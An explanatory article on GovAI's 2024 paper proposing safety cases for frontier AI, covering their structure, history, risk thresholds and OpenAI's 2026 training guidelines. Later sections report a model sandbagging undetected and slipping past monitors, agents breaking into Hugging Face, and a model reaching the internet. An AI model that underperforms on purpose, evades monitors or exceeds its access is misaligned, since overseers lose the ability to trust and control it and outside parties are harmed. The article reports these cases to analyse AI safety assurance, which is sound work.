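# "Safety Cases for Frontier AI" (2024), the GovAI paper co-authored by Leonie Koessler

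## The paper, its authors and the idea of a safety case

Frontier AI systems are general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Each time a company builds one, it has to decide whether releasing it would put the public at serious risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Buhl, Sett and colleagues, is a policy paper about how a company could justify that decision to itself and to others. Its five authors, all then at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published it in October 2024. They propose that developers write a safety case for each of their most advanced systems.

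In a safety case, a developer uses evidence and a structured argument to show that a system is safe enough for a particular operational context. The operational context is the setting in which people use the system, including who can access it and how. The authors use "safe enough" to mean that the system does not pose unacceptable risk. They adapted the definition from a 2007 UK Ministry of Defence standard but left out its requirement that the case be "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

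### The four components

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence.

The scope is the range of conditions under which the case holds. For an AI system, it specifies the system itself (its architecture, training and safeguards) and how people will get access to it. It also covers the changes that would require an updated case, such as further training or opening the system to more users, and can include an expiry date.

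Objectives define "safe enough". A typical objective is a risk threshold, which is a limit on risk itself, such as a yearly probability of a given level of harm. Other objectives are comparative. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, commonly set out to show that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. The regulator typically sets the objectives when the law requires a safety case. If the developer chooses them instead, a reviewer has to judge that choice as well as the argument that the system meets them.

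Arguments break the objective down into smaller claims that together imply it, and link each claim to the evidence that supports it. The evidence consists of observable facts, which can include test results, mathematical models, formal proofs, expert judgements and records of a company's plans and procedures.

Suppose a car maker argues that its self-driving car is as safe as a human driver on motorways in daylight. The scope is motorway driving in daylight, and the objective is to be as safe as a human driver. The argument might be that the car crashes less often than people do in the situations that cause most motorway deaths, and no more often in the rest. The evidence would be simulations and logged miles. A weakness in any one component can make the whole case fail. For example, if the company then uses the cars in a city at night, even excellent motorway logs don't show that they are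 safe there.

Unlike other ways of checking safety, a safety case requires the developer to support a claim about the outcome, that the risk is acceptable. A company that follows a checklist can tick every item and still release something dangerous, because the checklist may be missing an item. Claims that the design meets a standard, or that the company used the best available tests, can support the conclusion that the risk is acceptable but cannot replace it. The system is assumed unsafe until the developer convincingly argues otherwise, so if tests find nothing alarming, the developer still has to explain why they would have detected a danger if there were one. "Safety Cases for Frontier AI" does not require certainty. Evidence gives some reason to believe a claim, and later findings may override it.

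A safety case can easily leave out the explanation and present only the evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise a template for safety cases about cyberattacks that two of the GovAI authors, Buhl and Schuett, helped to write later in 2024. In the template, the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

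### Writer, reviewer, decision-maker

A safety case usually informs one major decision, such as whether to build, deploy, buy or license a system. The developer writes it, a reviewer checks it, and the people responsible for the decision, such as a board of directors or a regulator, use it to decide. Sometimes one body does both the reviewing and the deciding, as a regulator may. The paper's summary describes the typical reviewer as an independent third party, but its main text also allows for a reviewer inside the company, which is a much weaker check. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a later post for the UK government's AI institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues showed a process in which both the reviewers and the decision-maker can reject the case and return it to the writer with comments.

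Buhl and colleagues consider it best practice to sketch the safety case while the system is still in development, so that gaps show up early enough for the developer to change the design. The developer should then keep the safety case up to date after release. For example, if the case relies on the system refusing a certain share of harmful requests, the developer tracks the actual share and revises the case when someone finds a new way around the safeguards.

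Safety engineers think the AI literature has neglected this part of the method. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, object that AI researchers mostly test whether a finished system misbehaves. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that test flights without a crash would not be enough. They acknowledge that the GovAI paper discusses the whole life of a system, though briefly. That seems fair, since the paper recommends starting a safety case early and updating it often, but gives the subject about a page.

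### Where the idea came from

Safety cases began in British nuclear power, and accounts usually date them to 1965. According to Wilkinson's *Safety Cases* (2002), the Nuclear Installations Act of that year requires every nuclear plant to hold a licence before it operates. A standard condition of the licence, rather than the Act itself, requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case.

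Elsewhere in industry, safety traditionally meant obeying fixed design rules. Buhl and colleagues write that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s raised doubts about this approach, because the rules did not push companies to thoroughly examine the safety of their own systems. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people, and the British authorities set up an expert committee on major hazards. A chemical accident at Seveso in Italy two years later led to a European directive, under which Britain required manufacturers to write safety reports on their dangerous sites from 1984. Offshore oil and gas came under similar requirements after the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 men.

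Besides accidents, a general preference in British regulation for setting goals over prescribing solutions contributed to the change. Wilkinson notes that this preference goes back to Lord Robens's inquiry into health and safety at work, which reported in 1972. The inquiry was a planned review, not a response to a disaster. The change was gradual, and the Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of buying equipment only in 1996. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, place the wider shift towards goal-based regulation in the preceding two decades. Safety cases have since spread to aerospace, software and self-driving cars, though not everyone agrees on how well they have worked.

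The proposal to use safety cases for AI relies partly on this history. Feakins and colleagues roughly reconstruct the reasoning as saying that safety-critical industries use safety cases and their techniques can carry over to AI, so AI developers should use safety cases too. That conclusion loses its support if the AI versions leave out most of the established techniques. The objection has some force, but it does not refute the GovAI paper, which also gives reasons that do not depend on the use of safety cases in other industries. Writing an argument out in full exposes its gaps, and a method that leaves the choice of tests open can remain usable as the technology changes rapidly. Most of the available evidence on whether these benefits appear in practice comes from other industries.

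### The setting in 2024

Before the paper appeared, 16 companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, which are related to safety cases. A safety framework is a developer's company-wide policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from all its frontier systems. The companies made this promise in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, and were to publish the frameworks before the next summit, the AI Action Summit of 2025. When Buhl and colleagues wrote, four companies had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Magic. OpenAI's dated from 2023, before the Seoul commitments. By early 2025, companies had published more than eleven frameworks.

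In March 2024, *Safety Cases*, by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, proposed a way to organise a safety case for advanced AI, with four categories of argument that the GovAI paper later used. It focused on whether a system might cause a catastrophe. The GovAI paper adds more about institutions, covering who should write a safety case, who should read it and what a regulator might do with it.

The British government's AI Safety Institute, or AISI (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025), was planning "sketches" of safety cases for systems more advanced than any that then existed, with a focus on loss of human control. A sketch sets out the argument and evidence that researchers would expect to need, with guesses for the details they do not yet have. AISI had started work with two frontier AI companies, with the research groups Apollo Research and Redwood Research, and with GovAI,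 which was working on the types of evidence a safety case could use. AISI also noted that two developers had already included the idea in their plans. Anthropic had mentioned "affirmative cases" in its outline of rules for a later, more capable class of models, and one of Google DeepMind's levels of protection called for a safety case tested by a red team (people assigned to break the safeguards).

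AISI considered full safety cases for much more advanced systems impossible for the time being. "Safety Cases for Frontier AI" argued that developers could already write rudimentary ones for the systems of the day. A few months later, Buhl was more cautious in the AISI post she co-wrote, which said that nobody could yet write a "full and correct" safety case because nobody knew how to argue robustly that a frontier system is safe. The two positions are compatible only if a rudimentary case is worth having, and the paper's practical recommendations depend on that too.

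According to Feakins and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, two reports by large international groups of researchers, soon drew on the paper and on work by Clymer and colleagues to define safety cases.

### Safety cases and safety frameworks

A framework applies to every frontier system a company builds, while a safety case concerns one system in one setting. The frameworks in 2024 were broadly similar. They identified dangerous capabilities, such as help with building weapons, and set thresholds at which the company must add safeguards. These capability thresholds serve as a stand-in for risk. The frameworks also described how the company would measure the capabilities and outlined the safeguards it might use.

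A safety case's central claim might be that the system stays below every threshold in the company's framework, or that the company has put the promised safeguards in place. Buhl and colleagues do not think it is enough to show that the company followed its framework. The developer must also justify the framework by explaining why the thresholds lie where they do and why a system just below one is safe enough to release in the way the company intends. This requirement is demanding, but without it a company could pass by following a badly designed framework.

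The authors give safety cases three roles in relation to frameworks. The simplest is to document that the company has followed its framework for a particular system.

Another is to allow more flexible frameworks. A company may not know today which safeguards a system two years away will need, and a very specific promise could turn out to be wrong. With safety cases, a framework can instead require an outcome, for example that safeguards be sufficient to prevent unacceptable risk, and leave the company to show that each system meets the requirement. The drawback is that outsiders can check a specific promise far more easily than a judgement that safeguards are "sufficient", so much depends on the quality of the review.

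The remaining role of a safety case is to make frameworks better justified. Most frameworks assume that a system below the thresholds poses no unacceptable risk, and a safety case requires the developer to state and defend that assumption. The authors concede that a good framework should contain this justification anyway, but they see the safety case as a useful prompt for supplying it.

### The authors

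Marie Davidsen Buhl, the first and corresponding author, studied politics, philosophy and economics at Oxford and, according to GovAI, works on risk management, deployment policies and regulation. Gaurav Sett is the second author. Jonas Schuett had written about how AI companies should organise internal audit and divide responsibility for risk, and Markus Anderljung was lead author on a widely discussed 2023 paper about regulating frontier AI.

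Leonie Koessler, the third author, trained as a lawyer. She passed the German First Law Examination after studying at Humboldt University in Berlin and holds a Master of Laws from King's College London. According to her profile at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, she was an intern at the Court of Justice of the European Union and later worked for the German government, where she monitored how state agencies carried out federal laws. As of November 2025, the profile listed her as a predoctoral researcher at the initiative, a research scholar at GovAI and a research affiliate of the Institute for Law & AI. GovAI says her research focuses on the regulation and risk management of frontier AI, particularly the EU AI Act and risk thresholds.

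"Safety Cases for Frontier AI" draws on three of Koessler's earlier papers. In 2023 she and Schuett reviewed risk assessment techniques from other safety-critical industries. The GovAI paper cites that review when explaining that many known techniques are hard to apply to AI because nobody understands in detail how these systems work inside and people can use them for almost anything. The discussion of objectives draws on her 2024 paper on risk thresholds, written with Schuett and Anderljung, for dividing risks into bands and for treating capability thresholds as a proxy for risk. The third paper, which Schuett led in the same year, is about when regulators should set broad principles and when they should set precise rules, and it informs the comparison of safety cases with specific rules. "Safety Cases for Frontier AI" does not say who wrote which part, so its arguments have to be attributed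 to all five authors.

### What the paper leaves out

The authors deal only with frontier systems, which they see as the most likely to pose severe risks, although they think safety cases could also suit narrower high-risk tools such as AI for designing biological molecules. They concentrate on catastrophic risks, meaning harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or serious disruption of the social and political order. They chose these risks because company frameworks already concentrated on them. A safety case that follows the paper could therefore succeed while leaving out fraud, discrimination and most of the everyday harms that people associate with AI.

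The paper covers law and policy in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, the jurisdictions its authors knew best, so it offers little on Chinese developers or regulators.

Deployment is the paper's main example. The authors mention that a safety case could also inform an earlier decision, such as whether to begin training a system, but they do not develop this idea. They are less clear about systems that a company uses only internally. In a footnote, they say they are thinking primarily of "internal deployment", then add that safety cases may also inform internal deployment decisions. The first "internal" is almost certainly a slip for "external", since nearly everything else in the paper concerns release to outside users.

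## The paper's sample safety case for a widely available model

Buhl and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a short sketch of a safety case for an imaginary system of the kind companies were releasing in 2024. They do not claim that a case with this structure or content would be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems. But the sketch includes numbers where the rest of the paper is general, and much of the later debate about method concerns problems already visible in it.

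### The system and its limits

The system is a neural network with one trillion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. Its developer trained it on web text using 10²⁶ computing operations, then fine-tuned it with human feedback to be helpful, harmless and honest. Anyone with a free online account can use it through an API, an interface that lets people send requests to the model without getting a copy of it. An AI assistant monitors activity and flags suspected breaches of the usage policy to a member of staff.

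A system like this can become more dangerous after release even if the developer does nothing, because users find better prompts and programmers build scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. The sketch therefore includes buffers for a year of expected gains from prompting and scaffolding, and for further training with about a tenth of the original computing power. (The paper says "over 10%" but probably means up to 10%, since this is a limit.) Once the system has used up the buffers, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

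The training buffer is easy to apply because the developer can count the operations. The buffer for prompting and scaffolding depends on a forecast of what outsiders will invent, and a developer who guesses too low may not notice when their improvements exceed it.

The objective is that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, which the sketch defines as a yearly probability of 10⁻⁷ or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer argues that the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries to. To support this, the developer lists capability red lines and shows that the system crosses none of them.

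Buhl and colleagues list five pieces of evidence:

- a report identifying the risks, with external verification;
- the results of consulting named experts on where the red lines should lie;
- an evaluation report that includes the test script;
- a report by external red-teamers;
- a forecast of how much the system's capabilities will improve after release.

The argument depends heavily on the risk report. If the report misses a danger, the experts have no reason to set a red line for it, and the tests will probably not cover it.

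### One in ten million

A yearly probability of 10⁻⁷ means one such event in ten million years on average. Limits in other industries vary too much to give much guidance on whether this is strict. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. British rules on transporting dangerous substances treated a yearly probability of 10⁻⁴ as unacceptable, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels was 10⁻⁹. The sample objective is a thousand times stricter than the British limit and a hundred times looser than the Swiss one.

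No developer could show by observation alone that a system meets this objective. If each year independently carries a probability p of disaster, the chance of seeing no disaster in n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a given p with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%, which requires n to be about 3/p (the "rule of three"). For p = 10⁻⁷, the developer would need about 30 million years of operation without a disaster.

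These years measure operating time for the whole deployed system, so having millions of users does not shorten the wait. Even with a hundred equally risky systems running at once, the wait would be 300,000 years, and companies replace their frontier models far sooner than that.

The alternative is to estimate the risk using models and expert judgement. Koessler and colleagues explain that such estimates are unreliable for frontier AI because there have been few incidents to learn from, the worst outcomes are rare or unforeseen, and researchers poorly understand why the systems fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their systems can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence about malicious actors and society's weak points.

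### Capability thresholds as a stand-in

For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues recommend combining risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A company would first set a limit on acceptable risk, such as a maximum yearly probability of a mass-casualty biological attack. It would then model the steps from a system's advice to the release of a weapon, and estimate how skilled the system would have to be for the risk to exceed that limit. That level of skill becomes the capability threshold. The company relies mainly on this threshold when deciding whether to release a system, because testing for a skill is much easier than estimating the probability of an attack.

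Risk thresholds still give a company a common unit for comparing risks under this scheme, so that it doesn't accidentally tolerate far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder to declare a risk acceptable later, although it gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Until the estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

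The sample case roughly follows this scheme, with a numerical risk threshold at the top and capability red lines underneath, but it does not show how to get from one to the other. Experts who say that a system below a certain red line is safe enough are making a judgement about risk, whether or not they write down a probability, so the uncertainty remains in the choice of red lines. Elsewhere, Buhl and colleagues suggest that early safety cases may use broad qualitative objectives or capability thresholds and move towards direct measures of risk later. By that advice, their sample case uses a numerical risk threshold too early.

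### The inability argument

The sketch uses what Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument, in which a system is considered safe because it is not capable enough to cause serious harm. The argument has to work without safeguards, so the assistant that monitors users in the sample case is an extra precaution. The conclusion should hold even if someone switches the assistant off.

Clymer and colleagues set out the claims that a developer has to defend:

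1. A red team has identified the ways in which users or the system itself could cause unacceptable harm.
2. The team has designed proxy tasks, which are tests that a system would have to pass if it could carry out those strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after the developer fine-tunes it to do them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will keep failing as it learns or as people modify it during the period of deployment.
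6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies, compared with the people and systems that might use them.

The last claim is especially hard to support, because no red team will think of everything that millions of users might try.

Clymer and colleagues describe three other types of argument for systems capable of serious harm. A control argument is that safeguards such as monitoring prevent the system from causing that harm. A trustworthiness argument is that the system will reliably behave as intended. A deference argument relies on the judgement of AI advisers that are at least as credible as human decision-makers.

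### A worked example for cyberattacks

A month after the GovAI paper, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presented a much more detailed inability argument for cyberattacks. It uses a qualitative objective, "no unacceptable cyber risk", because the evidence is not precise enough to support a numerical one.

The template divides the risk into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technically competent person who is not a security expert uses the system to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer must show that the system cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the system must break into a target to find a hidden string of text. To set the pass mark, evaluators need to know how well non-experts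 and apprentices do on the same exercises without the system's help.

Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest scenarios, reasoning that a system that cannot help with basic attacks is unlikely to be dangerous in other scenarios. This assumes that AI systems acquire skills in roughly the order people do, but a system that fails an easy exercise might still succeed at a harder one that nobody tested.

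The template also lists "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might fail. Evaluators may be tempted to choose tasks the system does badly. A hostile state may have a private collection of software flaws and use it to train the system better than the evaluators could. The system might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues considered this very unlikely for the models of 2024.

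Proxy tasks cannot cover entirely new kinds of attack, so for those the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the system offline. Part of this "inability" case therefore depends on the developer reacting in time. "Safety Cases for Frontier AI" notes that harm could spread faster than the developer can respond, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

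*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) expanded this part of the template into an explicit argument that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. The argument has three claims resting on evidence and four supporting assumptions. If these seven components are independent and all of them must hold, the confidence in the conclusion is the product of the confidence in each. For 95% confidence overall, each component needs about 99.3% (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With lower figures, chosen for illustration, the overall confidence fell to about 20%.

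Barrett and colleagues warn against reading too much into these figures. The components are not fully independent, because the same staff and budget may support several of them. A more thorough case can also score lower, since every extra uncertain claim reduces the total. Several different lines of evidence for the same claim could raise confidence. Barrett and colleagues also found that making the estimate can improve a safety case even when the resulting number is poor.

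Suppose a developer is 95% confident in its whole argument. To keep the total yearly risk below the sample objective of 10⁻⁷, the risk in the remaining 5% of cases, where the argument is wrong, would have to be below two in a million. The developer would need a separate reason to believe that, and the sketch does not provide one.

Buhl and colleagues expected this kind of problem and list agreement on method as the first technical challenge for safety cases. Agreement is hard because the idea is new to frontier AI, the systems are opaque and have open-ended uses, and experts already disagree about how much assurance existing tests provide. They advise developers to start writing safety cases anyway, since practice will improve the method, but tell decision-makers not to rely on them until the methods are more robust. An early safety case is therefore mainly a way to learn, although the company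 still has to decide whether to release the system.

### When the system becomes capable

Buhl and colleagues predicted that the main focus of safety cases would shift away from inability arguments. If capabilities kept growing, systems would eventually cross the dangerous thresholds, and developers would have to argue that these capabilities would not lead to unacceptable harm. Buhl and colleagues added that methods for supporting such arguments were not yet well established, and that the stakes would be higher by the time developers needed them.

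For cyberattacks, this happened within two years. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. Even that uncertainty defeats an inability argument, because the developer has to show that the system lacks the dangerous skill.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold in the company's safety framework. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another test from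 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. Such a model would almost certainly fail the much lower bar in the cyber template.

OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. It justified the release by pointing to safeguards and the model's behaviour, which correspond to what Clymer and colleagues call control and trustworthiness. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests when tested with attempts to bypass its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company added classifiers to detect abuse and monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions, and initially limited advanced cybersecurity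 work to a small group of testers. Buhl and colleagues had suggested that developers might have to narrow the scope of a safety case in this way as systems became more capable.

The evidence for the new arguments also has weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. But a developer can no longer dismiss sandbagging as beyond the ability of current models, as Goemans and colleagues could in 2024. This also weakens any inability argument about Astra in other areas, such as biology, because a low test score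 is convincing evidence of inability only if the system was trying to do well.

### The missing engineering

Feakins and colleagues find that AI safety cases lack risk management that begins before anyone builds the system. In this process, engineers identify the hazards, eliminate those they can, and reduce the likelihood or severity of the rest. A named person or organisation then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues warn that without this work a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made.

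"Safety Cases for Frontier AI" gives a simple example involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model learns about these weapons from its training data, which is too large for the developer to remove every relevant passage. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds further training because refusals sometimes fail, and records the remaining risk. The safety case covers these steps and the final test results.

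The GovAI paper is less open to this criticism than most of the work that Feakins and colleagues discuss. In a box on "living documents", it advises starting a safety case early and updating it, so that developers build safety into the design. The developer uses the early sketch to choose safeguards, such as filtering the training data, and keeps records that may later serve as evidence. According to the box, nuclear regulators commonly comment on early drafts.

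But the sample case follows little of this advice. Its evidence consists of expert consultation, tests and forecasts, with no record of a design decision that made the system safer. The omission is understandable in an inability argument, since a system that cannot cause serious harm needs few safeguards. It matters more once the system is capable of such harm, because the developer then has to explain why its training and safeguards work. OpenAI's account of Astra does describe changes during development, including stricter isolation of training and interventions in the pre-training data. The engineers' criticism therefore applies more strongly to the safety cases companies need now than to the one sketched in 2024. Feakins and colleagues have not solved the problem of evidence either. They expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for frontier AI, and their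 own example relies on existing AI safety research.

### Systems with adversaries

Another objection is that the comparison with aviation and nuclear power is misleading because AI risks involve adversaries. Safety engineers mostly work on complicated machines whose parts they understand and can test separately, and a part such as an aircraft engine does not try to evade inspection. But a criminal using an AI system will look for a request that gets past its safeguards, and a misaligned system might do something similar. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields, and that moving from one to the other raises practical difficulties.

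Adversaries also make the statistics less reliable, because the rule of three assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year. If someone discovers and publishes a reliable way around a model's safeguards, the risk can rise suddenly, and earlier years of safe operation are little help in predicting the risk in the following week.

A safety case can still take adversaries into account. In the control arguments described by Clymer and colleagues, the developer assumes that some users and AI systems will follow the best harmful strategy available to them, and has to show that a red team playing their part cannot succeed. This replaces an estimate of how often things go wrong with a judgement about whether the red team is as good as the real attackers. Developers can improve that evidence by hiring better attackers and giving them more time, but they cannot test against a hostile state's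 private tools or a trick nobody has thought of yet. The objection therefore counts heavily against a figure such as 10⁻⁷, but much less against requiring a developer to explain why its safeguards would hold.

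## Safety cases inside a company: the proposal and OpenAI's 2026 guidelines

A company can write safety cases before any law requires them. Buhl and colleagues think these cases could inform the company's own decisions and reassure customers and governments.

### What the paper asks of developers

In the process the paper outlines, a designated team writes the safety case, an internal review team evaluates it, and senior management makes the decision. Someone other than the writers and reviewers should stress-test the case. The authors suggest dividing these duties according to the Three Lines Model, a corporate risk management scheme in which the teams that build a product manage its risks day to day, a separate risk function challenges them, and internal audit checks both.

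The most consequential recommendation is that companies commit not to deploy future generations of systems until a safety case has passed internal review. Buhl and colleagues want companies to write safety cases for the next generation, but only to "consider" making this commitment for that generation. A company can make the commitment and still follow their advice not to rely on safety cases yet, if it treats passing review as necessary for release but not sufficient.

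After release, the company should update its safety cases at regular intervals and in response to problems. It should share them with governments in particular, and consider giving redacted versions to research organisations, the public and businesses that build on the model.

The usual alternative is to give management separate pieces of evidence, such as test scores. Buhl and colleagues think a written argument is more useful to board members who have never worked with the model, because they can see why each result matters and under what conditions the conclusion holds. If a safeguard stops working, staff can trace which claims depended on it. Experts who disagree can find out whether they dispute the evidence or the reasoning.

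"Safety Cases for Frontier AI" counts two kinds of cost. Keeping records and turning them into an argument takes work, though templates and shared standards can reduce it. A safety case also presupposes fairly good risk management, so a company that lacks it has to pay to improve. According to the paper, companies that already keep their Seoul commitments should face little extra cost of this kind. The paper leaves out the cost of delay. If a company holds back a product whenever the case fails, delay could easily cost more than the paperwork. Delay is also central to the later argument about whether companies would comply.

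Choosing the reviewers is also difficult. An ethics board is relatively independent, but its members may have little time and little hands-on experience with frontier models. An internal safety team knows the models well but is less independent of the people who built them. Buhl and colleagues write that safety cases in other industries have suffered from errors and confirmation bias when they lacked a capable reviewer. They suggest bringing in outsiders to supply evidence, check particular claims or review the whole case for the board. A new review body could start by giving advice and gain the power to decide once it has experience.

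### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published early guidelines for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for attempts that score well. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It expects that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

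A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes what the documentation has to cover:

- **Alignment training.** People and automated tools check the training data and tune the graders. AI agents find and repair flawed exercises in which a model could get a high score by cheating. The company also tracks whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
- **Containment.** Engineers harden the sandbox (the isolated environment in which the model runs) and the research infrastructure around it, and red teams keep looking for ways out. The company keeps tamper-proof records of what its agents do.
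- **Monitoring.** Monitors have to catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and staff have a fixed time to respond to high-priority alerts.

OpenAI's guidelines resemble the GovAI paper in several ways, but that does not show that the paper influenced them, since both draw on older industries. Both call for someone to challenge the safety case before the decision. Under OpenAI's guidelines, another team member writes a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and estimating the risk independently, and the training team has to respond. The paper gives more general advice to assign stress-testing to a separate function. It also mentions a "risk case", a counterargument to the safety case that a third party writes for a regulator.

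The two proposals differ more on who decides. In the paper's proposal, a review team checks the case before leadership sees it. At OpenAI, the senior reviewers include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can reportedly veto the run. OpenAI's older rules gave no single reviewer that power. Under its *Preparedness Framework* from April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership can reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Individual vetoes are stricter because the head of safety can stop a run even if everyone else wants to continue. But the reviewers are all senior employees, so OpenAI has mostly chosen expertise over independence.

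OpenAI's guidelines also go further than the paper on responding to problems. Buhl and colleagues want an updated safety case when someone finds a new way around the safeguards, but they do not say the system must stop in the meantime. Under the guidelines, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The company must also have a plan to immediately pause all affected runs if it discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole. The senior leader in charge of a run is directly responsible for its safety case, and this counts in performance reviews. After a serious misalignment incident, OpenAI is supposed to investigate the cause and publish its findings.

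When OpenAI published the guidelines, it was still putting them into practice and expected them to change.

### Dissent and outside review

A written dissent is only useful if its author feels free to criticise a colleague's project. In October 2026, soon after the guidelines appeared, three safety and alignment employees whom OpenAI had just fired wrote to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its safety cases programme. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. They denied leaking information to the press and said that they had acted within the norms of the time. The letter gives only their side and does not show that anyone has toned down a dissent. But OpenAI cannot stop people from doing so with a procedure alone,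 because dissenters still depend on the company for their jobs.

Outside reviewers are less exposed to this pressure. Under the guidelines, auditors get enough access to check the claims in the safety documentation, which is also open to internal oversight bodies such as the board's Safety and Security Committee. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. These organisations have both expertise and some independence, a combination Buhl and colleagues considered hard to find inside a company.

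However, their access matters a great deal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An assessor who sees only what the company selects can check whether the argument follows from the evidence, but may miss evidence the company left out.

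### Training before deployment

The GovAI paper mostly discusses whether to release a system, while OpenAI's guidelines are about whether to continue training one. This reflects a change in where the risks arise. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A safety case finished just before release would have come too late to prevent this. The UK government's AI Security Institute observed in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that risks were now emerging earlier, during development.

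OpenAI's own framework already made this distinction. It requires safeguards before deployment for a model at the High capability threshold. At the Critical threshold, which Astra reached in cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

A safety case for training does not have to cover everything that could go wrong after release, such as misuse by millions of people. In November, OpenAI described safeguards for three stages of a model's life: research, use by staff and release to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. This brings OpenAI's process closer to the one in the GovAI paper. It also covers the decision about internal use, which the paper barely discusses.

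The company also reported that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, so the guidelines appeared during the pause. Frontier training now takes place without live internet access. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI could use these measures as evidence in a control argument, but it would still have to argue that 35 seconds is fast enough and that the monitors would detect a capable model trying to avoid them.

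### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The revised policy puts more weight on published risk reports, which describe the risks a developer has observed but do not necessarily conclude that the system is safe. Since September 2025, Google DeepMind's framework has called for a safety case review before the external launch of a model that reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, and before some large internal deployments.

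Google DeepMind's promise is the closer of the two to what the GovAI paper recommends, but it is narrower. Buhl and colleagues want a safety case for every new generation of systems, including those below the thresholds.

### When nobody can make the case

Safety cases for systems with dangerous capabilities need arguments that researchers cannot yet support well. Safeguards have proved easy to get around, and a capable system might behave well in tests only because it can detect that it is being tested. Developers may therefore need evidence about the model's internal workings, which they mostly lack. Buhl and colleagues list several research fields that might help, such as interpretability (the study of those workings) and formal verification, but say they are at an early stage.

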